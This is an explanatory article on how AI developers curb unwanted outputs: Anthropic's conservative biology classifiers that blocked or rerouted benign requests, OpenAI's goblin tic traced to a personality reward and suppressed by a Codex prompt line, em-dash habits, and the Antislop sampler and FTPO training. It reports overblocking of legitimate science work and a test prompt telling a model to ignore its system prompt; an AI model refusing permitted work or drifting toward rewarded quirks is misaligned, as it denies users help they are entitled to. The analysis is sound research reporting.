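In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually broad classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Developers at other companies had to set up this fallback in their own software, or flagged requests would be refused. At launch Anthropic called the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and warned that they would sometimes flag benign technical work. A fallback disrupts the user's work less than a refusal does, so a company can justify a broader classifier. The older model may still be a poor substitute for someone who chose the newer one for its skill in biology.

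According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly blocked almost all biology questions at launch. It believed Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it found harmful and beneficial work hard to tell apart. For example, producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Filtering by meaning solves the problem of alternative wordings, but even a correct reading of a request may not reveal what the person intends to do with the answer, because two people with opposite aims can ask the same question.

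Independent testers soon triggered the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. In tests by the organisation Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions. Testers using Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI, another testing organisation, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, but its average across all of Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

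Benchmarks contain far more advanced science than everyday conversations do, so most users would have seen fewer fallbacks than these testers. But the results show that a low average can hide near-total blocking of one subject. The fallbacks also made the model harder to measure, because the Claude Code programming tool recorded each switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

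Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, then brought it back around the beginning of July. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported that the returning model had a new classifier that might cause false positives. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Anthropic still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The 85% figure does not measure how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

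Professional biologists gained less. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, advises against using these models for professional biology research or drug development. Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, so users may also have to pay for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

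One way to reduce such mistakes is to consider who is asking. Harmful requests should be rarer among users a company has verified as working scientists, so it can set a higher threshold for blocking their requests. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers signals of an account's trustworthiness. Considering who is asking addresses intent more directly than a better reading of the text would, but the company has to collect more information about its users and guard against stolen or dishonest accounts.

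Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad filter because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI development needs to slow down enough to be safe. He writes that whether anyone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

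## The goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

Anthropic's classifiers judge one exchange at a time, but mentions of goblins in the output of OpenAI's models were a nuisance only because they kept recurring. OpenAI traced them to a training reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company gave that model a written instruction not to talk about goblins.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. It gave no starting rate, so both words may still have been rare. The company did not find the increases alarming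 at the time.

With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that the goblins clustered in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its name was "Nerdy", and its system prompt told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the difference in frequency:

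$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

The rate of goblin mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere. OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly across personalities. That is reasonable, but another possible explanation is that people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

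GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes chat logs from Barron Roth, a Google employee, in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 wrote "goblin" to him several times in one day, apparently where a person might write "thingy".

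### How OpenAI found the reward

OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning and that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Using the same task controlled for subjects such as fantasy games. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

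That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were or establish what raised them. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI could have separated the effect of the word from that of the style by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in the same answers and scoring them again. If the scores had hardly changed, the reward would have been favouring the style rather than the word, and it might later have promoted some other whimsical word.

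OpenAI also doesn't explain why the creature was a goblin. Commenters on *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that engineers have long blamed gremlins for mysterious faults and that an early Unix manual describes a gnome deep in the system. A model trained on a lot of old programming humour would already have learned such metaphors by the time it was rewarded for nerdy playfulness. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

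Rewards may also cause other verbal habits. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on words such as "delve" that language models overuse in scientific writing. One study it covers, by Juzek and Ward, identified 21 such words and found signs that training on human preferences contributed to their overuse, but its small experiment with human readers could not determine the mechanism. OpenAI had an advantage in finding the cause of the goblins because it could inspect its own rewards.

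### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it had to explain why goblins also appeared without that prompt. It tracked how often they appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 2% of answers to 6%, the rate without it might also have tripled, from 0.02% to 0.06%.

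Such a spread is unsurprising, because the model uses the same weights under every prompt. OpenAI also describes a loop through which the habit could grow:

1. A reward gives high scores to a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a goblin.
3. The model writes goblins more often in its practice answers.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
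5. Fine-tuning on them makes the model still readier to write goblins.

The reuse of old answers matters most for GPT-5.5, because it can carry a habit into a model that never had the original personality. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and unusually many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This reuse explains the evidence well, but OpenAI does not report training one model with those examples and another without them, which would confirm the explanation, so it is unclear how much of the habit spread through the data and how much directly through the shared weights.

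Training a model to have a personality can also cause changes that are harder to notice than mentions of goblins. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes have consequences, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

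### Four remedies

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so these changes came too late for it, and OpenAI added an instruction to the model's system prompt in Codex.

| Remedy | What else it affects | What it leaves in place |
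|---|---|---|
| Retire the Nerdy personality | Every Nerdy answer, including those without goblins | The habit in the weights, and the third of mentions that came from elsewhere |
| Remove the reward | Possibly some wanted playfulness | Habits that existing models have already learned |
| Filter training data by creature words | Useful examples that mention a creature | Metaphors with creatures not on the list |
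| Instruct the model in the system prompt | Possibly other answers, since the model reads the instruction every time | The habit in the weights, and GPT-5.5's behaviour outside Codex |

Retiring the Nerdy personality was effective in the short term but coarse, because it took away an option that some people had deliberately chosen. If Nerdy's users had moved to the other personalities and seen goblins at the lower rate found there, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI reports that mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped when it retired the personality.

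The data filter is also coarse, and how coarse depends on details that OpenAI has not published. A search for bare strings would discard many programming examples, because "progress" contains "ogre" and "controller" contains "troll". Matching whole words avoids that problem but would still discard examples about internet trolls or keeping pigeons off a balcony. Overblocking does less harm here than in a filter on answers, because dropping a fine-tuning example doesn't interrupt anyone's conversation, and the model has already learned about pigeons in pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data is a larger undertaking, which the Deep Ignorance experiments tried with dangerous biology.

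Removing the reward is the most precise of the four if the diagnosis is right, because it removes the cause of the habit, but it doesn't change a model that has already been trained. OpenAI could have fine-tuned GPT-5.5 again on answers without goblins and has not explained why it didn't. Adding an instruction was certainly quicker.

### The instruction in Codex

The instruction became public when OpenAI posted code for Codex on GitHub. Willison (2026) quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation. It forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other animals or creatures unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to Kyle Orland of Ars Technica, quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). The instructions for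 earlier models in the same file don't contain it, according to a longer extract on Slashdot.

Outsiders could only guess at the reason until OpenAI explained it. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, noted that system prompts are usually as short as possible, so he assumed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot (Engadget, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*). Others suspected a publicity stunt. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied this and told Roth that behaviour like that in his logs was one of the reasons.

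The exception for relevant creatures distinguishes the instruction from a keyword filter. A programmer who asks Codex for a fantasy game needs goblins in the code, and one who asks about a Unix "zombie process" needs the word "zombie" in the answer. A filter that looks for strings can't make exceptions for relevance, and neither can a simple ban on the word during sampling, a technique that the Antislop project refines. The instruction leaves the model to decide what is relevant to the user's request, though the model may be too strict. For example, a goblin is a sensible suggestion when someone asks for a list of monsters without naming any, but it is hardly "unambiguously" relevant.

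OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it drew up its list of creatures. Most uses of "frog" in the fine-tuning data turned out to be legitimate, so a rising count would have been a poor reason to treat the word like "goblin". Wu and colleagues propose two measures that make the difference explicit. For a word $p$ and $N$ responses, they are

$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in } i\}, \qquad U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in } i\}\,A_{i,p}$$

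$I_p$ is the share of responses that contain the word. $A_{i,p}$ is 1 if a reader judges at least one use in response $i$ unnecessary or inappropriate and 0 otherwise, so $U_p$ is the share of responses with at least one such use. For example, if "goblin" and "frog" each occur in 20 of 10,000 responses, and readers object to the word in 17 of the "goblin" responses and 3 of the "frog" responses, both words have an $I_p$ of 0.2%, but $U_p$ is 0.17% for "goblin" and 0.03% for "frog". A program can compute $I_p$ by searching for strings, but a person or another model has to read the responses to determine $U_p$.

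It is hard to say how well the instruction works, because OpenAI has published no rates for GPT-5.5 with and without it. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* describes a small outside test through the API, with ten attempts for each question and model. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times without a system prompt, and GPT-5.4 chose it three times. Neither chose it with the Codex prompt. But when asked to name a creature beginning with "G" and to ignore its system prompt, GPT-5.4 named a goblin three times with the Codex prompt and never without a system prompt. Naming goblins in an instruction may make the model more likely to mention them, though three in ten is too few to tell.

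When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. The test used the whole 3,500-word prompt, so any part of it could have caused the change. Repeating the test with only the goblin lines removed would show whether they were responsible.

GPT-5.5 hardly mentioned goblins in these tests even without the prompt, and the post presented this as evidence that the habit did not come from training. OpenAI's later account is more convincing because it draws on training records and far more conversations. If a habit appears in 1% of answers, ten attempts would miss it about 90% of the time. One-word answers also leave no room for metaphor. A commenter got goblins in every other reply after asking ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and then telling it he liked a goblin joke.

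The instruction only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI has been open about this. For anyone who wants the creatures back, its account includes a command that acts as a small keyword filter. The command deletes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions and starts Codex with the rest.

### The em dash

The em dash, which many readers take as a sign of machine-written text, is a more widespread habit. For a long time ChatGPT kept using it even when people told it to stop. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the chatbot would now obey if users put the request in their custom instructions, the preferences saved in their settings, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. heise online's *Sam Altman* notes that people who gave no such instruction would still get the dashes. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT achieves a new level of intelligence* found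 replies to Altman's post from users who gave the instruction and still got them. OpenAI had made the model better at following instructions but had not changed its default style.

Measurements from a few months later show a larger change. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had models write essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, without a system prompt. Some prompts banned markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, and some banned em dashes as well. The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

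| What the prompt banned | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.51 | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 |
| Markdown | 8.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 |
| Markdown and em dashes | 3.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 |

Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 was still slightly above the human average under an outright ban, while GPT-5.4 was well below it without any instruction. Since Freeburg used no system prompt, the drop most likely comes from changes in training, which OpenAI has not described.

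Freeburg proposes that models learn to favor dashes from markdown, which uses them to separate parts of a text, and that later training strengthens or weakens this tendency. There is little direct evidence for this. An untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version produced none. But the differences between companies suggest that fine-tuning has a large effect, as it did for the goblins.

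Em dashes are easier to ban than goblins in one respect, because a writer can nearly always replace them with commas, colons or full stops. A total ban therefore does little harm except when someone needs an exact quotation. The Codex prompt bans em dashes unless the user explicitly asks for them, whereas in November 2025 users had to ask ChatGPT not to use them.

### The GPT-6 models

Models whose training began after OpenAI found the cause should show whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and GPT-6.1 Sol. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any company and give no count of goblins or em dashes for GPT-6. OpenAI's announcement of Sol and Luna addresses stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but gives selected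 examples instead of rates.

Users' impressions offer only weak evidence that the goblins are less conspicuous than they were in April. One user complained on the forum Hacker News that Astra's prose was denser and harder to read than that of earlier models, while a Chinese reviewer praised its fiction but found that a popular-science piece repeated itself. Neither complaint concerns creatures. OpenAI charted the weekly rate of goblins and gremlins for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the same chart for GPT-6 would show whether the rate has fallen.

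## Antislop: banning overused words during generation and in training

OpenAI's instruction in Codex relied on GPT-5.5's judgment of when a goblin was relevant. A developer with access to the logits can instead target the word directly, most simply by banning its token during sampling.

### Banning one token

Suppose a model is explaining a software fault and has just written "a little". It gives "goblin" a probability of 0.5, "gremlin" and "creature" 0.2 each, and "bug" 0.1. Assume for now that each word is a single token. If the developer sets the logit of "goblin" to minus infinity, softmax divides each remaining probability by their sum:

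$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_{\text{goblin}}}$$

The other words' probabilities sum to 0.5, so each of those words becomes twice as likely. A developer can also lower the word's logit by a smaller amount. Lowering it by 2 multiplies the word's weight by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, before softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Change to the logit of "goblin" | goblin | gremlin | creature | bug |
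|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowered by 2 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Set to minus infinity | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

After "goblin" is banned, the model writes "gremlin" or "creature" four times out of five. The plain word "bug" also becomes more likely, but only in proportion to its probability before the ban.

OpenAI offers programmers this control as logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 for each chosen token. In an example from its guide, banning "pot" after "To make soup, you'll need a" might lead the model to write "saucepan" instead. That works for someone who only dislikes the word "pot", but not for someone who wants no cookware in the answer.

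### Why tokens make word bans clumsy

A word's tokens change with capitalization and a leading space, so banning "goblin" and "goblins" may take eight entries. Each model family also numbers its tokens differently, so a list made for one bans the wrong tokens in another. According to *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, a post on the company's forum, "time" is token 2435 for GPT-3 and 1712 for GPT-4.

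Longer words are harder to ban. If a tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. Banning "atonic" comes too late, because the model has already written "cat" and must continue it as some other word.

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. Their program banned every token that shared a beginning with any word on the card's forbidden list. In an extreme case, one of the 194 Italian cards forbade "per la miseria", a mild exclamation that contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". The program blocked 2,171 of the model's 262,145 tokens for that card, compared with 469 for an average card.

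A ban can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes how the text game AI Dungeon let players ban words from their stories. When its developers lowered the logits of " Paris" and " par" and asked for the capital of France, GPT-3 answered "France is a country".

### Finding the overused phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, set out to suppress thousands of phrases at once without this damage. They use the word "slop" for phrases that a model writes far more often than people do, such as "voice barely above a whisper". To find them, they have a model write 2,000 pieces of fiction from prompts on Reddit and calculate a ratio for each word and phrase $p$:

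$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

Here $f$ is how often the phrase occurs in each body of text. The human frequencies come from a general library of word frequencies for single words, and from Reddit fiction and old books for phrases. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the output of Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text, and phrases like "heart hammered against ribs" were 1,192 times as frequent.

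Such large ratios partly reflect how rare the phrase is in human writing, since hardly anyone names a character Elara. The comparison for single words is also flawed because it measures fiction against general text. Words such as "whispered", "nodded" and "muttered" were among the most overused for most of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues profiled, but human novelists also use them more than journalists do. Some of the listed words therefore indicate fiction rather than machine writing. The list also has to suit the task, because a business email has different clichés from a fantasy story.

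The settings for a 2,000-entry list are 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. The developer can exempt words from the list by hand.

### Backing up and choosing again

The Antislop sampler replaces the part of the software that picks tokens. It lets the model write freely and checks the text for listed phrases. When a complete phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and picks again. If "catatonic" is on the list, the model can still write "cat" because the sampler only goes back when the whole word appears. The method can also catch patterns with variable wording, and in one test it eliminated sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from a small model's output.

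The developer chooses a strength $s$ between 0 and 1, which sets how far the probability of the first token falls:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The sampler then discards every candidate whose probability is less than a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the highest probability. In the software example, a strength of 0.2 lowers the probability of "goblin" from 0.5 to 0.005. "Gremlin" and "creature" are now the most likely candidates, at 0.2 each, so a fraction of a tenth puts the cut-off at 0.02 and the sampler discards "goblin".

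The sampler still allows a listed word when the model has no good alternative. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The sampler lowers the probability of "Tapestry" from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "Mural", has only 0.0005. That is less than a tenth of 0.0099, so the sampler discards "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90% of listed phrases in ordinary stories and allowed them all when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

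This gives a word ban an exception similar to the one for relevant creatures in OpenAI's instruction. But the sampler measures only how strongly the model favours a word, so it can't always distinguish a word the text needs from one the model uses out of strong habit. If a model gave "Elara" a probability of 0.99 after "Princess", a weak ban would let the name through, just as it did with "Tapestry".

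Going back to replace banned phrases slows generation. The sampler produced 69% less text per second with a list of 1,000 phrases, and 96% less with 8,000. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases, since few people need such long lists and their software wasted some work by checking the text in chunks. Even so, a company with millions of users would be unlikely to accept a 69% drop in output speed.

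### Training the preference into the weights

Every time the sampler backs up, it produces a training example made up of the text so far, the token that began the listed phrase, and the plausible alternatives at that point. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives might be "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". A developer can train the model on these examples so that it avoids the phrase without a special sampler.

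The usual method for training on preferences is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It takes a preferred text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$ and minimises this penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

$\pi$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the original model assigns to it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original.

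DPO normally compares whole answers. *TokenRatio* (2026) points out that this is a poor fit for a model that chooses each token separately. If a good story and a bad one differ in hundreds of places, the penalty does not identify "Elara" as the problem. Training on single tokens solves this, but DPO's formula has two other weaknesses. The penalty depends only on how likely the preferred token is relative to the rejected one, so the model can lower it by making both less likely, provided the rejected token's probability falls further. The penalty also never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart even after the preferred token is more likely.

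Paech and colleagues designed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to avoid both problems. Its main term compares logits at a single position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

$\Delta_c$ is the lead of alternative $c$, meaning its logit minus the logit of the rejected token, and $m$ is the target lead. The weight $w_c$ is 1 while the alternative's logit is below the rejected token's, and it shrinks to 0 as the lead grows to $m$. With the default target of 2, training stops pushing "Nadia" upwards once it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "Elara".

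Two further terms penalise changes from the original model's logits. A lenient term covers the rejected token and its alternatives, whose logits have to change, and a strict term covers the rest of the vocabulary. Both use logits because changing one token's logit changes the probability of every other token. In the goblin example, the probability of "bug" rose from 0.1 to 0.2 although its logit stayed the same. A penalty on changes in probability would have made training lower that logit to compensate.

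These safeguards are necessary. When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the limit on the lead, the model suppressed 98% of the listed phrases, but its writing score fell from 68 to 20 out of 100 and its output degenerated into repetitions of single words.

### What the experiments found

The main tests used Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 entries, and scored 1,000 stories for each combination of method and list. The sampler at full strength suppressed every listed phrase, and its writing scored slightly higher than the untreated model's. Plain token banning produced text full of repetition and spelling errors, and its writing score fell to 28 with the longest list.

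The table compares the two training methods, which used the same examples. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The diversity score measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the untreated model at 100.

| Training and list size | Listed phrases suppressed | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
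| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO clearly did better than DPO, but it had side effects. With the shortest list, the model lost about three percentage points on MMLU and nearly four points on long stories. Oddly, the longest list did the least harm on both, which may mean that much of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs.

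The comparison also somewhat understates how well DPO can perform. Training with both methods continued until the model preferred the alternatives in 85% of examples, but in a separate test, writing quality under DPO dropped sharply once that share passed 40%. With $\beta$ raised from 0.1 to 1, DPO reduced quality by less than 1% and suppressed about 75% of a list of 1,000 phrases, while FTPO suppressed 94% of the same list.

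Results on other models were mixed. Mistral Small suppressed 89% of a list of 1,000 items with no loss of quality. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and the model then suppressed 66%.

FTPO changes the model's weights to make a word less likely, but the word stays in the model's vocabulary. In one experiment with the default settings, the logits of rejected tokens fell by 3.9 on average and those of the alternatives rose by 1.2. Together, these changes make a rejected token about 170 times less likely relative to an alternative. For a habit of style, this is close to removal, because the habit is only a tendency to choose the word too often. Nobody appears to have run a relearning test on these models.

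### What the quality scores measure

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the long stories, and GPT-5 gave the main score, for spelling, formatting, coherence, consistent tense and perspective, repetition and overall quality. These criteria are well suited to detecting a broken model, so the collapse in quality under token banning is convincing. But they are a poor test of whether the prose became less clichéd, and the difference between 67.8 and 68.9 means little. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which language models judged writing little better than chance and failed to recognise slop. Paech and colleagues ask for human readers to repeat their quality measurements.

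A high vocabulary diversity score does not show that writing is free of slop, so people still need to read it. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) collected 19,928 emails, essays, posts and chat messages from 18 models. By one standard measure, every model had a more varied vocabulary than human writers in every kind of text. A fall in diversity within one model, such as the drop from 100 to 74 with DPO, is still a sign of damage.

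People also disagree about what slop is. Roongta and colleagues cite a study in which expert readers hardly agreed on which texts were slop. The overused words also change over time. In Roongta and colleagues' data, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did, so a list of clichés from 2024 would now suppress words that models mostly no longer overuse.

### Whether new phrases replace the old ones

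The suppression rates count only phrases on the list, so a model that replaced every "Elara" with "Isolde" would get a perfect score. According to a comment in Antislop's published settings, new slop emerges after the first ban, and later rounds can catch it. But the same settings prevent those rounds from adding any words or phrases, at least for the list of 2,000.

Paech and colleagues have some evidence that new overused phrases don't completely replace the old ones. After training, the Gemma model's new list of overused phrases resembled the profiles of human authors more than any other model's list did. FTPO also trains several alternatives at once, which spreads the probability among them. But the alternatives are tokens to which the model already gives high probability. If "goblin" were the rejected token, training would make "gremlin" more likely, along with other words, unless the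 developer had listed it too.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured replacement directly, using the names of characters in 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Their main measure is the probability that two characters picked at random share a name:

$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

$N$ is the number of characters and $c_i$ is how many of them have name $i$. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and all the others have different names, $SR$ is 0.038. If ten of the 20 are renamed Hemlock and the other ten Fitzwilliam, $SR$ drops to 0.018, although 20 characters still have an overused name.

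When a prompt told models not to use their 20 most common names, the part of $SR$ due to the old names fell from 0.070 to 0.002, but the part due to new names rose from 0.002 to 0.014. Gemma 3 27B wrote "Hemlock" 44 times in about 200 stories. Names also became stranger, and the share of English names that appear in an official register of real names fell from 52% to 20%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that such lists only displace slop. Their data suggest that the lists also reduced repetition, because the share of characters with one of the five most common names fell from 46% to 23%.

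That test used instructions, which work differently from a token ban. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that when a model avoided mentioning forbidden concepts, they could often still be recovered from inside it, and its output drifted towards closely related ideas. In the Taboo experiment, Gemma 3 4B gave valid descriptions on 91% of cards when told which words to avoid and on 96% when the software went back after each forbidden word. People guessed the answer from 23% of descriptions written under instructions and 38% of those written under the two kinds of software constraint. Only eight people took part in the guessing, so that difference could be due to chance.

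Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO, without any instruction about names. Its $SR$ was 0.044, compared with 0.091 for the ordinary version. "Elara" was no longer among its three most common names, but "Tiber" still appeared 47 times, down from 68. The trained model repeated its most common English sentence openings half as often, but its most common Spanish opening was as frequent as before, so a list of English phrases evidently has little effect on other languages.

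Their own remedy counts how often each name has been used. A model writes the story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names, and a program picks a set whose names have been rare so far. This reduced $SR$ by 95% but used 3.3 times as many tokens. Three readers compared pairs of stories and preferred the new names in six of the eight cases where they reached a decision, which is too few to rule out chance. They did not find the stories more creative. Someone who reads only one story cannot tell that the same name appears in hundreds of others.

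*Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026), which Paech wrote for Liquid AI, applies the method to a fault that can be identified without judging style. Small reasoning models sometimes repeat a passage such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until they run out of space. Training against the token that starts the repetition cut the share of answers with such loops from 10.2% to 1.4% in one model and from 22.9% to 1% in another. Scores on test questions rose because the models reached an answer. Here too, the first round exposed new tokens that started loops elsewhere. A second round reduced the loops further, but training too long in a single round often created new ones.

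## Golden Gate Claude: steering a model through its internal activations

A developer can also intervene earlier, by changing the activations that the model uses to compute its logits. Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration on 23 May 2024, when it let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened one feature, a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought nearly every answer back to the bridge.

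Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that when a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate", partly because of the bird's "striking orange color". Anthropic took the model offline after 24 hours.

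### How Anthropic found the feature

Two days earlier, Anthropic had published the research behind the demonstration, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The researchers wanted to break the model's activations into parts that people can interpret. Single neurons are poor candidates because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The researchers started from the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than dimensions if the directions can overlap slightly.

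They looked for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they trained on activations from the middle of Claude. Its first half turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a strength $f_i$ for each of millions of features, and its second half tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from those strengths:

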